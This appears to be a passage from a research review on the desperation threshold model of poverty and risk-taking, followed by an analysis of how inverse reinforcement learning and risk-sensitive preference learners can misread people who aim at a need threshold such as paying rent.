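| Subjective | A cubic curve fitted slightly better than a straight line, but not significantly | A V-shape, with significant slopes on both sides. About 4% of answers were below the turning point. |

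So only one of the four analyses supports the V-shape. There, the slope below the turning point was 19 times as steep as the slope above it, and a V also appeared when the researchers moved the turning point so that 11% of answers were below it. However, the downward slope in the main version depends on fewer than 200 monthly answers. The researchers also used a computer to find the turning point that fitted best, and the tests of the two slopes don't seem to account for that search, which makes a V easier to find by chance.

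De Courson and colleagues suggest that a polynomial can miss a change at the very bottom because it has to fit the whole sample at once. They also think people may judge their own situation better than a researcher can, because people know their own savings and prospects. For example, a household whose costs exceed its income in one month may have had a large bill and paid it from savings.

The subjective measure also has a problem, because all three questions ask about the risk of losing something. Someone with a low score may still be able to meet their needs but fear that this won't last, and the model predicts caution for that person. Someone in a panic might also report both a worse financial situation and more willingness to gamble, as de Courson and colleagues acknowledge.

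### More extreme answers among the poorest

The study better supports a less specific prediction, that poor people's answers should vary more than richer people's even if no V is visible. If researchers measure resources imprecisely, or if people's thresholds differ, a group of poor people will include some who are just above their thresholds and others who are well below.

De Courson and colleagues called someone a risk avoider if they turned down all seven gambles, which meant preferring a sure €100 to a gamble worth €400 on average. A risk taker accepted at least five, which meant choosing the gamble over a sure €500 or more. The table also includes the richest groups, whose figures come from a longer version of the results in Du Buisson de Courson's thesis.

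| Group of monthly answers | Risk avoiders | Risk takers | Average number of gambles accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17.4% | 6.0% | 2.31 |
| Poorest 5%, objective measure | 34.7% | 8.4% | 1.94 |
| Poorest 5%, subjective measure | 23.7% | 12.0% | 2.29 |
| Richest 5%, objective measure | 10.4% | 6.2% | 2.47 |
| Richest 5%, subjective measure | 15.5% | 4.7% | 2.32 |

On the subjective measure, the poorest group accepted almost the same number of gambles on average as everyone else, but had twice the share of risk takers and a larger share of risk avoiders. Comparing only the averages would have suggested that feeling poor made no difference. On the objective measure, the increase in risk avoiders was clear, but the increase in risk takers was not statistically significant.

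These are percentages of monthly answers, and one person could give up to twelve. The 12% that were risk-taking amount to about 29 answers, which might come from only a handful of people. The significance tests treat the answers as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. About 90% of the risk-taking answers in the survey came from outside this group, so most extreme risk-taking must have had other causes.

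The utility function doesn't describe the most cautious people. Under this function, the gamble is always worth at least about €135, so nobody should refuse all seven gambles, but the objectively poorest people did so in more than a third of their answers. Even the richest groups accepted fewer gambles than the function predicts. This may be partly because the function is a straight line well above the threshold, so it leaves out the ordinary caution that a concave curve would add.

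### Other explanations for the survey results

Poverty might result from how much risk people take. People who gamble too much may lose their money, and people who never take a chance may miss profitable opportunities, so both would be common among the poor. De Courson and colleagues reply that risk-taking wasn't stable enough for this explanation. But stable differences between people accounted for about 48% of the variation in the answers, so reverse causation could explain part of the pattern. Changes within the same person are better evidence. In the same data, people took less risk when their income fell relative to their costs, which supports the model's prediction of caution but not its prediction of desperate risk-taking.

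There was also little sign that poorer participants misunderstood the questions or answered carelessly more often than others. About 6.5% of all answers were inconsistent, meaning that someone refused a gamble after accepting a worse one, but this was no more common among people with fewer resources. If careless people had reported extreme values for everything, the richest 5% would have given unusually varied answers, and they didn't.

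As a further check, De Courson and colleagues looked at choices between €100 now and a larger sum in 90 days. If poor people were simply giving more extreme answers, both very patient and very impatient answers should be more common among them. On the subjective measure, the poorest group gave more impatient answers (31.2% against 13.5% overall) but fewer patient ones (15% against 18%). On the objective measure, both were more common, at 30% and 22.4%, and the answers varied 44% more than in the full sample. They conclude that the pattern is specific to risk. Their results support this for people who felt poor, but careless answers remain a possible explanation for those with the lowest incomes relative to their costs.

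People might also choose differently if the money were real. Du Buisson de Courson cites Holt and Laury (2002), who found that real and hypothetical choices follow a similar pattern, but that as the stakes rise, people are more cautious with real money than they say they would be. The survey may therefore overstate how many people would risk a sure €500.

### Risk-taking just before benefit payments

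Benefit payments allow a better test of cause and effect because people who depend on them run short of money at predictable times, whatever their personality. *Temporal Instability of Risk Preference among the Poor* (Akesaka, Eibich and colleagues, 2021) used a US survey of older people who received Social Security, the public pension, on the 3rd of each month. Interview dates were effectively random, so the study could compare people interviewed before payday with similar people interviewed after it.

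The survey asked people to choose between a safe job and a risky one that was equally likely to double their income for life or cut it by some fraction. Among 527 people who got more than half of their household income from Social Security, risk tolerance was 0.43 standard deviations higher in the week before payday than in the week after. People who depended less on Social Security showed no such change, though the difference between the two groups wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.106). Akesaka and colleagues found a similar rise before payday among older people in Japan, where pensions arrive every two months.

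The desperation threshold model doesn't readily explain this result. Being short of money for a few days barely affects how well off a person's lifetime income will leave them, so a pure risk response shouldn't change the choice between the two jobs. Du Buisson de Courson calls the result an oddity and suggests that falling short creates a risk-taking mindset, which people apply even to decisions that can't solve the immediate problem. Such a mindset would be closer to a temporary change in preference. Akesaka and colleagues found no change in cognitive ability around payday, but heavily dependent people were about 8 percentage points more likely to report feeling depressed before payday, though the difference was significant only at the 10% level.

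Carvalho and colleagues (2016) compared low-income Americans before and after payday and found no difference in their choices between gambles. Akesaka and colleagues think older people may be more sensitive to running short of money.

Other evidence comes from behaviour with real consequences. Du Buisson de Courson reports a study by Foley (2011), which found that in US cities that pay most welfare benefits at the start of the month, crimes committed for money increased as the month went on. This finding fits the model better than the lifetime-income gambles do, because stealing can meet an immediate need.

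### The wider case for the model

The same researchers (de Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle, 2026) make a general case for the model in *Explaining the paradoxical effects of poverty on risk taking*, published in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. They assume that some basic needs are all-or-nothing. For example, a tenant who pays 90% of the rent can still be evicted. An extra dollar is therefore worth little to someone far below the threshold for meeting such a need, a lot to someone near it, and little again to someone well above it, which produces an S-shaped utility curve.

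An earlier version of the article, in Du Buisson de Courson's thesis, explains why the curve must flatten at the bottom. Once people have too little to meet any of their needs, losing more can't deprive them of anything else. A welfare system or the option of defaulting on a debt can also flatten the curve, at a higher level, by limiting how bad things can get.

The S-shape resembles the one in prospect theory, but it depends on what people have and need, not on what they have gained or lost. Suppose two tenants each owe 1,000 and have 900, one after losing 500 and the other after winning 500. The desperation threshold model predicts the same choice for both. Prospect theory can predict different choices if each tenant still measures gains and losses from the amount they had before.

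Basic needs are partly social, since they include whatever people must have to take part in society without shame. Du Buisson de Courson notes that the income people think they need rises about half as fast as their actual income. A need threshold can therefore behave partly like an aspiration level that adjusts to experience.

Evidence from farming suggests that the model may apply to real decisions. Kunreuther and Wright (1974) studied farmers in Bangladesh, who could grow rice to eat or jute to sell, and farmers in the 19th-century US South, who faced a similar choice between corn and cotton. Selling a crop to buy food was riskier because prices varied. Farmers with medium-sized farms planted a smaller share of their land with the cash crop than those with large farms, as the model predicts for people just above the threshold. On the smallest farms, the share rose again. But the cash crop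 often also paid more on average, so farmers with very little land may have chosen it for that reason, despite the risk.

Several surveys have also found more risk-taking among the very poor, including studies of 206 Indian farmers, 87 Colombian adults and 23 Andean herders. The review in the earlier version of the article was presented as a guide to the evidence, not a strict test, because an informal search tends to turn up studies that fit the pattern. The review also left out surveys that tested only whether risk-taking rises or falls steadily with income, which typically find that poorer people take fewer risks.

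The article extends the model from individuals to societies. If people who steal are already close to the bottom of the curve, harsher punishments will do little to deter them, while a reliable safety net could remove their reason to steal. The safety net should also make people just above the threshold less cautious, for example about starting a business. Du Buisson de Courson cites a review by Rudolph and Starke (2020) in which 32 of 41 cross-national studies linked more generous welfare to less crime. These are correlations between countries that differ in many other ways, so they are weak evidence about how individuals respond to a threshold.

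The model's flexibility makes it hard to disprove. If poorer people in a survey take fewer risks, its supporters can say that nobody in the sample was below the threshold. Studies of natural disasters and civil unrest have found both increases and decreases in risk-taking, and the model can fit either result, depending on where people started and how much they lost. Du Buisson de Courson replies that some results would count against it, such as people with middling resources taking the most risks. A failed prediction is also harder to explain away when an experiment sets the threshold or a survey asks people whether they can meet their needs.

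### What people in poverty report doing

The model assumes that people have an idea of their basic needs and adjust how much risk they take according to their chances of meeting those needs. In *Living on the Edge* (2026), Wolff, Carbuccia and colleagues examined these assumptions through an online survey of 300 people in Britain and interviews with 14 people on very low incomes in France. They found that some needs were common across settings, while others depended on where and how people lived.

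Most people just above the threshold put safety first. Cheating, stealing and other risky or antisocial behaviour appeared only in rare cases of severe hardship without outside support. People's accounts therefore fit the prediction of caution better than the prediction of desperation.

People may be reluctant to admit to stealing, and 14 interviews can't show how common it is. Theft is also much more drastic than accepting a coin flip for €800, because it can lead to prison and harms someone else. Even if theft is rare, people may still be willing to take milder risks.

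Many participants coped by relying on family, friends or institutions. Du Buisson de Courson admits missing this entirely when building the models, and warns against forgetting that the desperation threshold is a toy model. Social support may help explain why the objective measure in the French and British survey worked poorly, since it counted only income and costs. By that measure, a tenant who is 100 short of the rent looks equally desperate whether or not a sister will lend the money.

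## Theory: what choices can and cannot reveal to a learner

De Courson and colleagues could ask people about their income, housing costs and fears, but a system that learns preferences often has only a record of what people chose. How much it can learn from that record depends on what it assumes about how people choose and on how much their circumstances varied.

### Three ways to learn from one tenant

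Suppose a tenant owes 1,000 in rent every month and can always choose between a sure 60 and a coin flip for 120. In ten months the tenant has 900 and flips the coin. In ten other months the tenant has 950 and takes the sure 60. Three systems learn from these 20 choices, and each allows for occasional mistakes:

- The gains learner fits a utility curve to the amounts on offer.
- The totals learner fits a flexible utility curve to the money the tenant ends up with.
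- The target learner assumes that the tenant wants the best chance of reaching some hidden amount, and estimates that amount.

The offers never change, so the gains learner has to make the same prediction every month. Its best prediction gives each offer a 50% chance, which makes the probability of the 20 choices about one in a million. The learner treats the tenant as indifferent or random, although the tenant has made no mistakes.

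The totals learner can fit every choice with a utility curve that steps up at 1,000. If it assumes the tenant makes a mistake 5% of the time, the 20 choices have a probability of 0.95²⁰, or 36%. The target learner gets the same 36% with a target of 1,000, because a known target is equivalent to a step in the utility curve. More choices at this rent can only narrow down the threshold, not show which model is right. So far, the threshold could be anywhere above 960 and up to 1,010. If the tenant also flips the coin with 939 and takes the sure 60 with 940, it must be above 999 and no higher than 1,000.

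Now the landlord raises the rent to 1,100, and the tenant has 1,000. The sure 60 leaves the tenant 40 short, while the coin flip covers the rent on heads. The totals learner still has its step at 1,000. Both offers are certain to reach that total, so the step no longer affects its prediction. If its curve also bends slightly downward above 1,000, as analysts usually assume, it predicts that the tenant will take the sure 60.

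| Learner | Prediction at the new rent | Chance of paying if the tenant follows it |
|---|---|---|
| Gains | Either offer, with equal probability | 25% |
| Totals | Sure 60 | 0% |
| Target, linked to the rent | Coin flip | 50% |

Without the model's advice, the tenant would have flipped the coin and had an even chance of paying. That advice reduces the chance to zero, even though the model fitted all 20 choices.

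The target learner gets this right only if its model defines the target as the rent and its inputs include the new rent, how much money the tenant has, and whether the tenant has heard about the increase. If it had stored the target as the number 1,000, it would have made the same mistake as the totals learner. The totals learner could have avoided the mistake by counting the money left after rent, which would put the step at zero whatever the rent was. So the important difference is whether the model includes the rent.

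Choices made at a single rent can't establish that link, because 1,000 might just be a round number the tenant likes. If the learner initially assigns the two explanations equal probability, they remain equally likely after all 20 choices, which fit both. But if the rent rises to 1,050 while the tenant has 950, a tenant who wants to pay the rent should flip the coin, while one who wants to have 1,000 should take the sure 60. If the tenant has a 5% chance of making a mistake, a single choice to flip the coin raises the probability that the target is the rent from 50% to 95%.

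### Utility over total reward

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, study a general version of the totals learner. A person takes a series of H actions, each of which earns a reward, and cares about the utility of the total. The person's policy π, a plan for what to do in every situation, maximises:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\,U\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h\Big)\Big]$$

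Here r_h is the reward for action h. Most inverse reinforcement learning leaves out U and assumes that people maximise the average total reward. Then the best action depends only on the current situation and the time left, because money already earned adds the same amount to every option.

With a curved U, earlier earnings can change the best action. In an example from Lazzati and Metelli, someone chooses between a safe €50 and a risky action that pays €150 or nothing. Suppose the two risky outcomes are equally likely and U is the square root of total earnings. For someone who has earned nothing, the expected utility is 7.07 for the safe action and 6.12 for the risky one. For someone who has earned €1,000, it is 32.40 for the safe action and 32.77 for the risky one, so they take the risk. Economists call this decreasing risk aversion. A model that ignores past earnings would treat the switch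 as noise, just as the gains learner did with the tenant.

Lazzati and Metelli prove that if every action's result is certain, U doesn't affect the choice, because anyone who prefers more to less will choose the largest total. A learner therefore can't infer a person's attitude to risk from riskless choices.

### Why one environment is not enough

Even a complete record of what someone would do in one environment usually fits many utility functions. Lazzati and Metelli prove this with small examples. In one, a person chooses between action A, which is equally likely to pay 0, 0.25, 0.75 or 1, and action B, which is equally likely to pay 0.25 or 0.75. If the person chooses A and U(0) is zero, we learn only that U(1) is at least U(0.25) + U(0.75).

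Both curves in the table meet this condition. They disagree once action B changes to a 30% chance of 1 and otherwise nothing.

| Curve | U(0.25) | U(0.75) | U(1) | Value of A | Value of the new B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.99 | 0.505 | 0.597 | B |
| Gradual | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.99 | 0.748 | 0.597 | A |

The steep curve is close to a target of 1. Someone with that target has a 25% chance of success with A and a 30% chance with the new B, so switching makes sense. The gradual curve describes someone for whom 0.75 is about half as good as 1. Either person could have made the original choice.

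Choosing the wrong curve can lead to bad decisions even if the environment stays the same. In another of their examples, a person takes a sure 0.5 when a 9% chance of 1 is also available. One curve that fits this choice gives 1 about 11 times the utility of 0.5, so the two options have equal expected utility. Another gives 1 and 0.5 almost the same utility. A system that learned the first curve could replace the sure 0.5 with the 9% chance and calculate no loss. If the second curve were correct, the person would lose about 91% of the expected utility.

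Some environments reveal more about a reward function than others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example with two environments, in which every reward function that fits the best behaviour in the first also fits the best behaviour in the second, but some that fit the second don't fit the first. Demonstrations from the first produce a reward that works in both, while demonstrations from the second leave an ambiguity that can cause failures. According to *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), recovering the utilities of K outcomes from simple lotteries takes at least K lotteries with sufficiently different payoffs. The tenant's 20 choices involve six possible totals but only four distinct lotteries, so repeating them can't reveal the whole curve.

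### How varied environments identify the curve

Lazzati and Metelli also prove a positive result. If we could see all of a person's best plans in every possible environment, and the same U applied in all of them, we could recover U exactly. The proof uses the method that Bordley and LiCalzi describe for measuring a utility, known as the standard gamble. If a sure x is as good as a gamble that pays a high amount with probability q and a low amount otherwise, then:

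$$U(x) = q\,U(\text{high}) + (1-q)\,U(\text{low})$$

Lazzati and Metelli limit rewards to 1 per action, so no single gamble can cover the whole range of totals. The proof therefore combines three overlapping gambles to find U(1), then uses that value to work out the rest of the curve.

Nobody can observe every environment, so Lazzati and Metelli provide two algorithms for limited data. One of them, CATY-UL, tests a proposed utility curve. For each observed environment, it calculates how much expected utility the person's behaviour loses compared with the best plan under that curve. It accepts the curve if the total loss across environments is small enough.

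TRACTOR-UL searches for a utility curve that fits. It starts with a guess, finds the best plan under that curve, and compares the totals the plan would produce with the totals the person gets. It then lowers the utility of totals the plan reaches too often, raises the utility of those it reaches too rarely, adjusts the curve so that more money is never worse, and repeats. The curve it finds may be only one of many that fit. When Lazzati and Metelli ran it on one participant's answers, starting from three curves, the results had similar shapes but bent in different places.

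### What fifteen people said they would do

The data came from 15 members of their lab, who said what they would do in a game with five moves and four levels (low, medium, high and top). Players start at the medium level and have three possible actions:

- Staying put earns €0, €30, €100 or €500, depending on the level.
- Trying to climb earns nothing but has a one-in-three chance of moving the player up a level.
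- Cashing in earns twice as much as staying, but has a one-in-five chance of moving the player down a level, unless they are already at the bottom.

The researchers asked about various combinations of level, move and money earned so far. For 10 of the 15 people, the choice of action depended on the money earned. This supports Lazzati and Metelli's criticism of models that ignore past earnings, but it doesn't show that anyone had a target. One careless answer could also have been enough to count a participant among the 10.

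A player at the high level has two moves left and will cash in on the last one. Staying now leads to another €300 in all. Cashing in now leads to €400 with an 80% chance and €260 otherwise. Climbing leads to €1,000 with a one-in-three chance and €200 otherwise. The table compares a player whose utility is the logarithm of total winnings with one who wants to finish with at least €400 and, once that is certain, wants the highest average winnings.

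| Earned so far | Logarithmic utility | Target of €400 |
|---|---|---|
| €0 | Cash in | Cash in |
| €100 | Cash in | Stay |
| €200 | Climb | Climb |

Both players cash in when they have nothing and climb when they have €200. They choose differently only when they have €100, because staying then guarantees the second player's €400. The count of 10 measures whether past earnings affected choices, as they do for both players.

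Lazzati and Metelli also measured the share of the best possible expected utility that each person's answers lost under each of four utility curves. The average loss was 45% with a convex curve, 28% with a straight line and 13% with a square-root curve. Two people's answers lost no more than 1% under any of the four, so the game revealed almost nothing about the shape of their curves.

The fourth curve came from the participants' answers to eight standard gambles. It gave an average loss of 22%, so a generic square root described their play better than curves based on their own answers. Lazzati and Metelli suggest that people struggle to apply their attitude towards a single gamble to a sequence of moves, and that the square root may happen to suit this game. Either way, the result casts doubt on the idea that one utility curve carries over from one kind of choice to another.

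### The assumptions that exclude targets

The theorem about varied environments assumes that a person has the same U everywhere. A tenant whose target changes with the rent violates this assumption, because no fixed curve can describe the tenant's choices both before and after a rent increase. Adding environments would then rule out every curve instead of just narrowing the set of possible ones. A learner that tolerates small errors would settle on a compromise curve that describes the tenant badly at both rents.

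Lazzati and Metelli also assume that the learner knows the reward and infers only the utility. In the tenant's case, the learner must therefore know about every source of money. If a sister lends the tenant 50 each month and the learner has no record of it, the step will appear at 950 instead of 1,000. If the loan varies from month to month, the step will appear at different places, and the learner may infer a smooth slope instead. Lazzati and Metelli consider learning the reward and the utility together more interesting and more difficult, and leave it to future work.

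Finally, they require U to be continuous and strictly increasing. Continuity excludes a true step at 1,000, and strict increase excludes the flat stretches on either side of it. A very steep continuous curve can come as close to a step as we like, but in practice their algorithms also need a limit on steepness. In the experiments with TRACTOR-UL, the curve could be at most 10 times as steep as a straight line. If totals ranged from 0 to 2,000, the utility of 1,000 could exceed that of 999 by at most 0.5% of the full utility range. Allowing a curve 10 times steeper would require about 100 times as many demonstrations under TRACTOR-UL's guarantee.

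### When noisy choices rank people wrongly

Lazzati and Metelli assume that people follow their best plan. Most preference learning instead uses a noisy rule, such as the Boltzmann rule. Combining this rule with a standard utility curve can make cautious people look bold.

Take the exponential utility function (1 − e^(−ax))/a, where a higher a means greater risk aversion. For a sure 50 against a coin flip for 100, the difference in expected utility is:

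$$\frac{(1-e^{-50a})^2}{2a}$$

As a increases from zero, this difference grows and then shrinks, because a very risk-averse person's utility curve is so flat above small amounts that the options have similar utilities. The table shows the result with the rationality parameter β set to 0.2.

| Risk aversion (a) | Sure amount worth as much as the coin flip | Predicted share choosing the sure 50 |
|---|---|---|
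| 0.01 | 38.0 | 82% |
| 0.025 | 24.6 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 73% |

The person who would swap the coin flip for 6.90 should be the most willing to take the sure 50, yet the model predicts that this person takes it least often. The same problem means that an observer who sees someone take the sure 50 in 82% of choices cannot tell from that rate whether a is 0.01 or about 0.058.

According to Sung and Wincelberg's *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026), Apesteguia and Ballester (2018) proved that this happens with the two most common families of utility functions, exponential functions and power functions (which include the square root), when everyone has the same amount of noise. Sung and Wincelberg prove that estimating each person's noise separately can't remove the reversals. Letting the noise vary with the options can't remove them either, provided that it changes smoothly.

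They illustrate this with two invented people with power utility. Anne is more risk-averse than Bob and makes fewer mistakes. Offered a sure $8 or an even chance of $4 or $12, Anne takes the sure amount 60% of the time and Bob 57%. If all the amounts triple, the model predicts 62% for Anne and 65% for Bob, because the difference in expected utility grows by a factor of 1.25 for Anne and 2.16 for Bob, while each person's noise stays the same. An analyst who saw only the larger stakes could therefore conclude that Bob was more tolerant of risk, even though he chose the safe option more often.

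*Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models* (2024) accepts the criticism of these models but argues that it may have gone too far. When both options are risky, a more risk-averse person doesn't always have a stronger preference for the safer one, even without noise, so a good model needn't always predict that they choose it more often. This defence doesn't apply to Anne and Bob, because their safe option is a certain amount. Sung and Wincelberg recommend other utility functions, such as mixtures of two exponentials, which don't force reversals.

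The same flaw could make a person seem to have a target when they don't. Suppose a person has exponential utility with a = 0.01 and takes the safer of two offers 90% of the time. Under the Boltzmann rule with a fixed β, adding 100 to their savings lowers this to 69%, and adding 200 instead lowers it to 57%. With this utility function, wealth doesn't affect which offer the person prefers. Their choices only become noisier, because the same difference in money now makes a smaller difference in utility. An analyst might wrongly conclude that the person had passed some threshold and stopped being careful.

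Noise also hides how much a target matters. If a tenant with 900 cares only about paying the rent, and paying it is worth a jump of J, the Boltzmann rule gives the chance of flipping the coin as:

$$P(\text{flip}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta J/2}}$$

A tenant who flips 90% of the time has a βJ of about 4.4, which could mean a jump of 4.4 with β at 1 or a jump of 44 with β at 0.1. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes more generally that behaviour under such rules depends only on the product of the reward and the noise setting β, so a wrong β rescales the whole learned reward. If the tenant always flips, the best estimate of βJ is infinite. A learner can then tell what the tenant prefers but not how bad eviction would be, which it would need to know before trading the rent off against something else.

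### When the whole model of behaviour is wrong

All these learners assume that people are trying to get what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without that assumption. They described a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into actions and includes all the person's biases. They proved that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable planner.

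Three explanations fit the tenant's choices. The tenant may want to pay the rent and choose well. The tenant may want to be evicted and always choose the worst way to achieve it. Or the tenant may want nothing and follow a fixed rule that happens to produce these choices. Changing the rent can distinguish a fixed curve from a moving target, but it can't distinguish these three explanations, because each can predict the same response to every rent.

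Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't resolve this ambiguity. The explanation that the tenant wants to be evicted is about as simple as the sensible one, since it only reverses both the reward and the planner. The explanation that the tenant follows a fixed rule may be simpler than the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs assumptions about what people want or how rational they are, and that it can't get these assumptions from behaviour. For the tenant, one such assumption is that people generally don't want to lose their homes.

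In practice, designers do assume a model of behaviour, so it matters how wrong that model can be before the learned reward becomes useless. Skalse and Abate (2024) brought together several years of their work on this question in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They studied three common models: people always choose the best action, follow the Boltzmann rule, or balance reward against keeping their actions varied (the maximum-entropy model).

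All three leave some ambiguity about the reward. Skalse and Abate prove that the ambiguity does no harm if the system uses the reward in the environment where it learned it, but that nobody can guarantee good results in a new environment. For example, the totals learner's step at 1,000 worked until the rent rose, which changed what happened to a tenant who ended the month with 1,050.

They also find that the model of perfect choice tolerates no errors in its assumptions about behaviour. The other two tolerate some, but they tolerate no error, however small, about how actions lead to outcomes or how much people discount the future. Any such error can leave the learned reward at least half the maximum possible distance from the true one.

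The discount rate is an example of how a small error can have such a large effect. Suppose a learner assumes that people value a reward one step away at 99% of its size. The learned reward might wrongly add 990 for entering some state and subtract 1,000 for leaving it one step later. At 99% the two cancel, so they don't affect the predicted behaviour and the data can't rule them out. If the true figure is 98%, they no longer cancel, and entering the state seems to bring a gain of 10. The two amounts can be arbitrarily large, so the false gain can be too.

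These are worst-case results. Skalse and Abate also prove that a tiny change in observed behaviour can lead to a large error, but they note that their proof relies on people who are almost indifferent between everything, which is unlikely in practice. They left prospect theory models to future work, and none of their three standard models includes targets.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that, given a suitable reward, the maximum-entropy model can perfectly fit any behaviour in which every action has some chance of occurring. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that people choose as the model assumes, and if they don't, the learned reward may not be theirs. More encouragingly, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that if a reward close to the true one can explain the person's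 behaviour, the reward learned from several environments transfers about as well as the person's own behaviour does, apart from the usual error from limited data. That condition fails for a tenant whose target has moved by 100, because no small change to a curve over totals can explain the tenant's choices.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes learning the link between behaviour and reward from tasks where the reward is known. For example, a designer could train a system on people playing games with a known minimum score, so that it learns to recognise how people behave when they need to reach a threshold. The system could then look for the same pattern in tenants whose rent it doesn't know. This depends on people treating the rent as they treat a minimum score, but Wyszynski and Diederich's participants, who had only a few seconds for each choice, hardly responded to the minimum.

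## Tests of systems that learn from risk-sensitive or satisficing people

Engineers have built several systems that learn from people who avoid risk or settle for less than the best. Most wanted to predict caution better and weren't looking for targets, so it isn't obvious whether their systems could represent one. A simple check is whether a system can represent the tenant, who owes 1,000, flips the coin with 900 in hand and takes the sure 60 with 950.

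### Learning caution from ten drivers

In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (2017), Singh, Lacotte and colleagues asked ten people to follow another car in a driving simulator as closely as they could without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the leading car made one of four manoeuvres at random, such as braking or speeding up. The system learned from about a minute of each person's driving and then predicted another minute.

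The researchers assumed that drivers judge an action by its average cost under the worst probabilities they consider possible:

$$\rho(Z)=\max_{q\in\mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}_q[Z]$$

Here Z is the uncertain cost of the action and 𝒫 is the driver's set of possible probabilities. The driver cares only about the average cost if 𝒫 contains only the true probabilities, and only about the worst outcome if 𝒫 contains every probability.

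One participant drove as if the chance of the leading car braking was between 50 and 85%, when it was really 30%. For this person, the system predicted the distance between the cars with 22% less error than a standard model that ignores attitudes to risk. Across the ten participants, the improvement ranged from 2.6 to 22%. But the researchers didn't tell participants the true probabilities, so this driver may simply have overestimated how often the other car would brake.

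The model fails the tenant check. Suppose the tenant thinks the chance of heads could be anything from 40 to 60%. The model values the coin flip at its worst case, which is 48 on average, so it predicts that the tenant takes the sure 60. Savings of 900 or 950 add the same amount to both options, so the predicted choice is the same either way. This property, translation invariance, is one of the four axioms that define the risk measures Singh and colleagues used. Because of it, the model can't represent a fixed target, whatever set of probabilities the system learns.

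The cost function could still include a threshold. Singh and colleagues gave the system a cost function whose slope changed when the cars were 2.5 metres apart, which is almost a collision. They chose that distance themselves, and the system learned only how much weight to put on being closer or further away.

The driving data were also too limited to identify some people's attitudes. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that one participant's driving in an earlier version of the game ruled out almost no probabilities. They proposed letting the system pick the manoeuvres most likely to produce an informative reaction, which made learning faster and more consistent in their experiments. But their system uses the same risk measures, so better data wouldn't help it find a target.

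### Prospect-theory values without a fixed target

Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, used a value curve from prospect theory, which might seem better suited to targets. They applied it to surprises, meaning the difference between what an action brings and what the person expected from it. The value z of an uncertain result Y is the amount that makes the surprises balance out:

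$$\mathbb{E}\big[v(Y-z)\big]=0$$

Suppose v counts losses double and is otherwise linear. With 900 in hand, the coin flip leaves the tenant with 1,020 or 900. Its value is 940, because the gain of 80 from 940 to 1,020 balances the loss of 40 from 940 to 900, which counts double. The sure 60 leaves 960, so the tenant takes it. With 950 in hand, the coin flip is worth 990 and the sure 60 leaves 1,010, so the tenant takes the sure 60 again. A differently shaped v could favour the coin flip, but it would do so at both levels of savings.

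This model therefore fails the check too, even though it has a reference point. The reference point moves with what the person expects, while the rent stays at 1,000. Ratliff and Mazumdar's method also requires a continuous curve, which can have a kink but not a jump. They smoothed the standard prospect-theory curve around the reference point because its extreme steepness there slowed learning and caused numerical errors. A designer could add a reward for paying the rent, but the system wouldn't learn that reward by itself.

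They tested the method only on simulated decision-makers. Some moved around a grid, and others chose between taking a ride now and waiting for a lower price, in a simulation based on real price data from Washington, D.C. In one grid test, the system learned from 10,000 simulated runs. On a scale where 0 means identical behaviour and 1 means no overlap, the learned behaviour differed from the true behaviour by 0.015 on average. When the system used an exponential curve instead of the prospect-theory curve that had generated the data, the difference was 0.054. These results show that the algorithm can recover a curve of the kind it assumes, but they don't show whether people have such a curve.

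### Robots that expect cautious partners

In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) tested prospect theory with real people. A person and a robot arm stacked cups together, and the person could aim for a stable tower worth 20 points or an unstable one worth 105 points that collapsed 80% of the time. The unstable tower was worth slightly more on average, at 21 points, so a robot using the Boltzmann rule predicted that people would build it and often reached for the wrong cup.

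Most of the 50 people in an online version chose the stable tower. In the laboratory, ten people built it in 75% of trials. When the robot used cumulative prospect theory to predict their choices, they finished sooner and the robot's arm travelled a shorter distance.

In a separate survey, Kwon and colleagues asked 30 people whether they would stop at a yellow light or drive on. Most said they would stop even when the light had only a 5% chance of turning red, although driving on had the better expected result. Cumulative prospect theory matched these answers much more closely than the Boltzmann rule did. This is limited evidence for the theory, because the researchers fitted both models to the same answers they used to compare them. Almost any model that can favour the option with the worse expected result would also have fitted better than the Boltzmann rule, which can never give that option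 more than a 50% chance.

With the standard parameter values from 1992, cumulative prospect theory wouldn't have predicted the cup stackers' choices. It overweights the 20% chance of success, so it scores the unstable tower higher, at 15.7 compared with 14.0 for the stable one. The robot predicted people correctly because Kwon and colleagues estimated new parameters from their choices.

A target explains the same behaviour. Someone who wants to finish with at least some points has a 100% chance of doing so with the stable tower and a 20% chance with the unstable one. The two explanations make different predictions if the person needs 50 points to win a prize. That person should build the unstable tower, but a robot that has learned a curve with its reference point at zero would still predict the stable one. The robot must also know the rewards and probabilities in advance, as Kwon and colleagues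 acknowledge.

### Copying the full range of results

More recent systems consider the variation in a person's results as well as the average. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2025) learns a probability distribution for the reward of each action, which helps when the same action can have different results. But it fixes the attitude to risk in advance. In most of the paper's experiments, the system considers only the average of the worst 5% of results. With money as the reward, such a system would always choose the tenant's sure 60, because the worst 5% of coin flips pay nothing. It could represent the tenant only if the reward it learned already included the rent.

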